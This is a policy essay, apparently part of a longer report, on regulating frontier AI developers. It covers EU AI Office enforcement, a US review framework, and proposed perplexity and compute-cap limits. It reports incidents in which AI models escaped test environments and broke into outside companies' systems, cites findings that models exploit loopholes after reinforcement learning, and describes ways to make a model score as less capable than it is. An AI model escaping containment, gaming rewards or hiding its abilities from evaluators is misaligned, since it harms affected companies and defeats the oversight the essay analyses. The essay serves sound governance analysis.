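Developers' conduct since then leaves little doubt that they have reason to game safety requirements. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI argues that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. ARI therefore wants Congress to pass a "rules-based" law. But several of the conditions it proposes are principles in the sense used here. For example, developers would have to add "adequate safeguards" to dangerous models, and officials could restrict a model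 that posed "substantial risks to public safety".

ARI mainly objects to developers setting the standard and then judging themselves against it. The evidence supports that objection better than it supports a preference for numerical rules. Anthropic set itself a bright-line rule when it promised to repeat its tests every three months, but it doubled the interval to six months after missing the deadline once.

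The fifth assumption has also held up, but it counts partly against the proposal. Schuett and colleagues treat regulators' lack of expertise as a reason to prefer principles, because developers then devise the precautions. But that lack also makes it harder for a regulator to notice thin testing or win an argument about it, which lowers *p*, the chance of an adverse finding. A government that adopts principles before hiring experts therefore gets duties it can't enforce.

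The European Union's duties on developers of advanced models began in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those developers, could not compel them to cooperate until August 2026. In March 2026, an official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including the training-data summaries that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

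Access to models also depended on developers' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access, while Anthropic refused to meet members of the European Parliament about its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

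### From a European duty to a developer's own criteria

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk under the AI Act, usually because its training used more than 10^25 operations, the developer must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risk, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the relevant harms, which include weapons of mass destruction, large-scale hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

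The Act gives few details about how to do this. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, and published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in another way that it complies with the Act. Georgetown University's CSET called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

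The table traces the duty to mitigate risk from the Act to the Code's commitments, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, to show how much the Code specifies.

| Where the duty appears | What the developer must do | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Nearly everything about the method |
| Code, Measure 4.1 | Set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them to the model | What counts as acceptable, and whether the model qualifies |
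| Code, Measure 4.2 | Decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model | Whether to proceed |
| Code, Commitment 5 | Add safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Which safeguards are enough |

The criteria are normally measurable tiers of capability, with a safety margin. But the developer chooses the tiers, so it also decides what counts as "acceptable".

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps beginners plan dangerous laboratory work. It considers the risk acceptable if beginners using the model score less than 20 percentage points above beginners using a search engine. Beginners using its new model score 24 points higher. The developer can add safeguards and test again, or decide that 20 was too cautious and raise the limit to 30.

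Under SB 53, California could demand a published justification for the new limit but could not reject it as too high. The EU's AI Office also lets the developer set the limit first, but can reject it because the law requires the developer to mitigate the risk, not just to follow its own document. The office could even object to the original limit of 20 if it thought that was too high.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also narrows the choice of methods. Signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If rival developers commission ten days of outside testing, a company that allows two will struggle to defend its choice. But this makes common practice the measure of good practice, so if all the leading developers cut back together, the standard falls too. Auditors create the same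 problem when they defend themselves by citing an industry norm.

Specifying what a broad duty requires can also narrow it. While the experts were still drafting the code of practice, seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

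### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Developers that refuse to sign the Code still have the same duties. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and must answer them in more detail. The Code is therefore a weak safe harbour, since signing makes dealing with the regulator easier but gives no immunity. This is a sensible use of detailed guidance, because a company that dislikes the details can take its own approach but must then persuade the AI Office that it works.

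### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use three main powers, which Christoph describes as escalating steps. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market.

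The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Negligence is usually easier to prove than intent.

Suppose again that a developer saves €20 million by doing little testing. If its turnover is €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so a greater than 1.3% chance of that fine would deter it. But a European start-up with a turnover of €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which is less than it saved. The threat of having to withdraw its model matters more to that company than the fine.

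Regulators rarely impose maximum fines, and someone must find a breach before they can impose any fine. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the new powers over advanced models had 36 people. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

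Employing 160 people would not be expensive. If each cost €150,000 a year, the total would be €24 million a year, compared with roughly $140 million for a single training run of 10^26 operations. Recruitment is probably harder than funding, because the companies the office supervises want to hire the same experts and can pay them far more.

The AI Office has also become responsible for AI systems built by the company that developed the underlying model, and for those inside very large online platforms. The legislative package that made this change postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI uses, such as in recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It did not change the dates for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. From 2 December 2026 the Act also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material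 or non-consensual sexually explicit content, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The safety unit has little more than one member for each of these companies.

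By then the office had an urgent case in the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had also disclosed that some of its models had got into the systems of three outside companies during cybersecurity tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Commission officials, however, told reporters that both companies had informed them before the news became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. In both accounts, the Commission depended on the companies to disclose what had happened.

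Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The subjects of these first requests included outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and whether models run in environments they cannot escape. In November the Commission asked both companies for more. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), its questions covered the number of incidents, any effects in the EU, changes to safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

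The Commission may lack the authority to act on the answers. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape during a developer's tests.

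The Commission could point out that one of the two OpenAI models, the company's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, was at or near release. It could also point out that signatories of the Code promised safeguards throughout a model's life, including development. But if the lawyers are right, that part of the Code goes further than the Act, which would partly support Meta's complaint about the Code.

The exemption is a bright-line rule in a law full of principles, and developers could arrange their work to qualify for it. A company could keep its most capable model permanently in "testing" while its own engineers used it for real work. The AI Office would then have to settle whether the model was on the market before it could examine whether the model was safe. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the duties to any model a company uses for more than evaluation, even if nobody outside the company has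 access.

The absence of a fine after four months is weak evidence about the office's resolve. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened formal proceedings within months, but none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks platforms nevertheless took the rules more seriously once the Commission was asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. Critics want the AI Office to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

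### Washington's unpublished framework

The American federal government has also relied on officials' judgement, but without a public standard for them to apply. Its involvement grew after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share frontier models with the government before release. The final order allowed 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

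By its own terms, the order authorised no mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the public version of the same model. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government, and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Twelve days later, the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

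The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and was still refusing to release information in early November. The framework excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A developer could therefore escape review by giving its model away, although few would give up their most valuable product to save 30 days.

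Secrecy does make structuring difficult, because a developer can't stop 1% short of a threshold it has never seen. OpenAI did what officials asked, but complying with officials' requests doesn't guarantee safety. On 21 July, 13 days after the green light, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. That doesn't prove the federal review was poor, because the escape happened during OpenAI's own tests and officials may have looked only at the risks of public use. Because the terms of the review weren't published, outsiders can't tell whether it covered containment.

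### Arbitrary power and how to limit it

Within days of the June controls, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article on the news site Transformer, argued against this approach and called the decision "entirely arbitrary". The decision had apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way round the model's safeguards, and it was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold for danger. Customers had also already started using the model. Because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over defence contracts, outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

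The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that the same secret power would let a president hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested. That risk gives developers a reason to spend money on pleasing officials that they might otherwise have spent on safety.

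An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing without an existing or new statute, and that courts would block any attempt to do so without one. Export law still gave officials a way to remove a model, but Congress wrote that law for other purposes, so it contains no test of when an AI model is too dangerous to release.

Defenders of official discretion can reply that these are faults of this framework, and that a government can limit discretion without giving up judgement. It can publish guidance on its concerns in advance, give reasons for each decision, and let a court review the decision. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, and to make the restriction temporary. Britain's independent panel on abusive tax schemes is one such limit on discretion.

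If developers know what officials will test, they can train their models for it, and they can learn from a list of past decisions what officials will tolerate. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing what they will test for but not the test items, so that developers know what to defend against but cannot tune their models to the test. For instance, officials might announce that they will check whether a model lets an unskilled attacker break into a hospital's network, but keep the practice networks secret and change them for each model.

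Officials also need a way to decide which models to examine. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that the trigger for examination, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should only be a first screen. Officials would combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for significant changes after training, and could update the criteria as the technology changed. This uses a bright line where an error does the least harm, because officials would examine a model that crossed it unnecessarily rather than ban it.

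### What supervision requires

The article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as giving officials both the power to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. Because this is risky, the article would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the danger of trusting officials, and supervision could work. It concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. Frontier AI plausibly meets the first two, since compute thresholds have quickly become outdated and the possible harms are severe. Whether supervision could work depends on what a government is prepared to provide.

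Supervisors need information that the developer has not selected for them. The AI Office can demand documents, but it has to know what to ask for. It has therefore opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers to report violations, and another for companies that build on developers' models. Compute records from cloud companies and regular access to unreleased models would help more. Schuett and colleagues' idea of placing regulators in developers' offices would help most, because an inspector who attended the meetings before a release would hear the doubts that staff left out of the final report.

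A regulator's staff need enough expertise to argue with the developer's scientists, but they don't all have to be permanent. The AI Office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Outside experts are useful for hard cases, but they can't replace officials who follow one company for years and notice when its new tests are easier than its old ones.

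The regulator must also be able to reject a developer's reading of its own duty, and its ability to do so depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence clearly shows inadequate testing in 30% of disputes, clearly shows adequate testing in 20%, and is inconclusive in the other half. The regulator wins 30% of disputes if it has to prove inadequacy, and 80% if the developer has to prove adequacy. If the regulator has a 20% chance of examining the case, *p* is 6% in the first case and 16% in the second. Deterring a developer that would save €20 million therefore takes a fine of more than about €333 million when the regulator bears the burden, but only €125 million when the developer does.

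One of the main attractions of a safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Code does this only in some cases, such as when a signatory wants to use a method below the state of the art. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex might have gone differently if the company had needed a regulator to accept its reading of the framework before the release.

Finally, supervisors need protection against capture, in which a regulator gradually adopts the interests of the companies it oversees. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and developers to collaborate closely but warn about this danger. An inspector who works in a company's offices learns more, but may make friends there or hope for a job. The EU requires members of its Scientific Panel to publish declarations of interest. Rotating which companies officials oversee, and making officials wait before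 taking a job at one, would address the same risk among permanent staff.

Governments can also put pressure on regulators. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The largest American AI developers can reasonably expect the same support. To avoid a quarrel with the US government, the Commission could accept weak promises from developers without announcing that it had backed down.

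The European Commission's procedures would make it hard to detect whether it was accepting developers' convenient readings of their duties. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Such talks require few resources, and companies may be franker in private. The Commission can also end a case by making a developer's promises legally binding. If it published those promises, and briefly explained why whenever it closed a case without any, outsiders could judge whether it was accepting convenient readings.

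## Proposed limits on AI capability and research compute

European and American officials have mostly let developers build more capable models as long as they take precautions. Two proposals from November 2026 would slow development. OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits on how capable their models become, and two researchers want to cap the share of its computing power that a company uses to improve its models. Critics were discussing how developers could game both limits before anyone had adopted them.

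### Limits that loosen as safeguards improve

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Superintelligence here means AI well beyond human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

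Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

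If developers did agree on a number, the arrangement would combine a bright line for when to stop with a principle, "sufficient safeguards", for when to start again. A developer could therefore game the measurement, or wait at the limit for a few costly months and then persuade itself that its monitoring was good enough. Anthropic narrowed one of its own security standards about a week before releasing a model that had to meet it.

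### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text.

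The model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, 80%, 25% and 40% in four successive guesses. Its log-perplexity is 0.80 and its perplexity is 2.24, so on average it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.24 equally likely options. Better models have lower scores, so a capability limit would be a floor.

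GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these differences are larger than they look: the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

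A more efficient training method can bring an equally capable model under a training compute threshold, but the model's perplexity stays about the same. One clear advantage of a perplexity limit is therefore that it does not become obsolete in the same way.

Better methods bring developers to the limit sooner. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's scores for the research organisation METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on a limit or on what counts as sufficient safeguards.

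### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own index of capability, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists:

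| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, although their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 might therefore have done little to slow progress in that time.

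Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the number by changing how it trains or tests a model. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 800. Its log-perplexity is 0.80 if its software splits the file into 1,000 tokens, but 0.89 if the software splits it into 900 longer tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove that difference. But each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so a company under a limit would still have a reason to pick code that is hard to predict.

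The limit also reverses the usual incentive in testing. Developers normally want high scores, which take either ability or cheating. Under a capability limit, they want their models to look weak, and almost any model can be made to do badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which makes its perplexity infinite even though it could still be extremely capable.

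Another version would be harder to spot. Suppose a model's true score is 0.70, the floor is 0.75, and a certain symbol makes up 1% of the test. If the developer trains the model to give that symbol a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in two, the score rises to about 0.76. The developer can then use reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover, to teach the model to use the symbol.

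Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think auditors would have to read a developer's training code and data. The auditors might also have to train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Even then, they might disagree about what counts as gaming. For example, a developer could have good technical reasons to stop training its models to predict the next token, which would also worsen the models' perplexity.

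Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide some evidence for this worry, as they found that models exploited loopholes more often after such training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also use the waiting time to find better pretraining methods. They could then apply them all at once when the limit loosened. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too.

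### How far apart the two companies are

Pachocki had conceded part of this before Kaplan wrote. He acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and leave out progress after pretraining, but he still proposed limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him from an interview published on 7 December: "We must establish a stopping point."

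Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would make gaming harder if a developer had to stop when any one measure reached its limit. If it had to stop only when every measure reached its limit, it could carry on by keeping the easiest one below its limit, as Nvidia did with the two American tests for chips.

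Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside companies, which OpenAI's two November essays left out. OpenAI's earlier policy would fill that gap. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supported mandatory national rules and independent verification in place of a system in which developers largely set their own rules.

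Checking would matter more here than under a compute threshold, because gaming would be harder to detect from statistics. A cluster of models just under a compute threshold is a warning sign, but a cluster at a capability limit may only mean that developers are complying, since they are all supposed to stop there. Researchers could look for models whose perplexity stays at the limit while their other test scores rise, but the Claude Sonnet models followed that pattern when there was no limit to avoid.

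Larsen and colleagues would still adopt a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and developers to amend the standard afterwards, and they think a test shared by all companies would be fairly easy to build. Their case depends on someone fixing the limit quickly, which accounting boards mostly failed to do with their own rules.

### Capping the share of compute used for research

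The second proposal limits what goes into AI progress instead of measuring what comes out. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power and then spend less of it on "capabilities" research, meaning work that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a copy of the plan published a day later, give an example of the shift:

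| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough and would use it to set up something more durable.

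The plan starts with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips. For research jobs, the log would record who started the job, the chip type, the hours used, the code and data, and any further jobs it launched. For customer use, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the results fed into training.

The company would next convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and the conversion rate can change research's share of the total. Suppose 100,000 H100s serve customers while 50,000 newer chips, each equivalent to three H100s, do research. Research then takes 60% of the total. If the company counts each newer chip as only two H100s, the share falls to 50% without any change in the work. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion rates so that outsiders could at least challenge them.

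AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, its methods and an estimate of its error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities work, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a mislabelled project used 2% of the compute in that category, one report would have a 45% chance of including it, and six reports would have a 97% chance. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong.

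A third-party auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a cap would put companies under much more pressure to cheat than disclosure alone would. They believe additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

The 6% is a forecast for a system that companies have yet to build, and its meaning depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all the company's computing power, a company reporting 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reports. If it is 6% of the reported share, the true figure could be only about 21%. Both readings assume that auditors can find chips missing from the logs and that two auditors would usually put the same project in the same category.

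Auditors would also struggle to check part of the customer category. Some customers have contracts that prevent the AI company from keeping their conversations, so the logs would show how many tokens they used but not what for. The cap would make this harder by raising customers' share of the total from about a fifth to about half.

A percentage cap also becomes less strict as a company grows. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips can use 20,000 for research. If it buys another 100,000 and uses most of them to serve customers, it can double its research to 40,000 chips without breaking the cap.

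### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen accept that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. Much research affects both safety and capabilities. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and a better test for dangerous abilities can also show the developer what to improve. Under a cap, managers would have a reason to describe such projects by their safety benefits. They could do so sincerely, much as the tax practitioners in Cuccia and colleagues' experiments took a favourable view of the evidence.

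Accountants face a similar question when they decide whether a lease is a rental or a disguised purchase. In both cases the company knows more than the auditor and gains from one of the labels. But a lease has fixed terms that an auditor can read at signing, while nobody knows for certain what a research project will achieve. A project that began as safety work might turn out to speed up training. Auditors could handle some of these cases by reclassifying a project's compute if its results later went into a more capable model, as companies restate past accounts. The proposed logs would help auditors trace where the results went.

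Dean and Larsen's main answer is to count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This rule leaves less room for argument than one based on a project's main purpose, but it also makes useful safety research that improves capabilities compete with ordinary product development for the same 20%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reached a related result with an economic model of how a company divides its computing power. In the model, committing to fixed shares before anyone knows which safety methods will work does little harm unless safety work also advances capability.

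The reform of lease accounting suggests another approach: making the label matter less. A regulator could cap compute for all internal research, whatever its purpose, and let companies apply for extra compute for safety projects. Auditors would then examine only the projects in those applications, and the company would have to justify each one. However, safety research would shrink if approvals were slow.

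Other limits run into the same difficulty. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the plan's supporters, elifland and romeo (2026), considered a rule that companies may use only models at least several months old for AI research. They judged a compute cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. But an auditor enforcing a lag would still have to decide which jobs count as AI research, as would California if it took up the recommended power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every such restriction needs verified compute records, because a company can otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

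### Adding a duty not to defeat the limit

Either limit could include a principle modelled on the general anti-avoidance rules in tax. For the perplexity limit, the principle might forbid changes that make a model score as less capable without making it less capable in use. This would cover the model that never writes Z, and any other trick with the same effect, without listing each one. A developer that switched to a new training method would have to show a technical reason for the change.

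The principle would help less with the shift to reinforcement learning. Developers were already using it heavily for good commercial reasons, so a panel would find it hard to call an increase abusive. The agreement would need to specify whether its purpose was to limit pretraining or capability in general. If the purpose was to limit capability in general, developers would do better to add a measure that covers reinforcement learning than to leave a panel to infer one.

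A backing principle would help a compute cap more, because so much of the cap depends on how compute is classified. Dean and Larsen come close to stating one when they write that the exact definition matters little so long as companies cannot use exempt compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. They also worry about companies moving research to outside computing power, which can happen without any deception. They propose that each company state explicitly that it does not do this.

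Such a statement would turn structuring into misreporting, which penalties can deter. Suppose a company could gain $500 million by having a friendly outside firm do its research, at an extra cost of $50 million. Under the cap alone, it would net $450 million without breaking a rule. If it also had to declare that it had no such arrangement, it would have to lie to get that money. If the chance of getting caught were 25%, the penalty would need to exceed $1.8 billion to deter the company.

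Dean and Larsen suggest first putting the disclosures in companies' SB 53 frameworks, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, then moving them as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports. Altman and Brockman's agreement would need a similar change, since a duty not to defeat the agreement's purpose would have little force if only the developers applied it.
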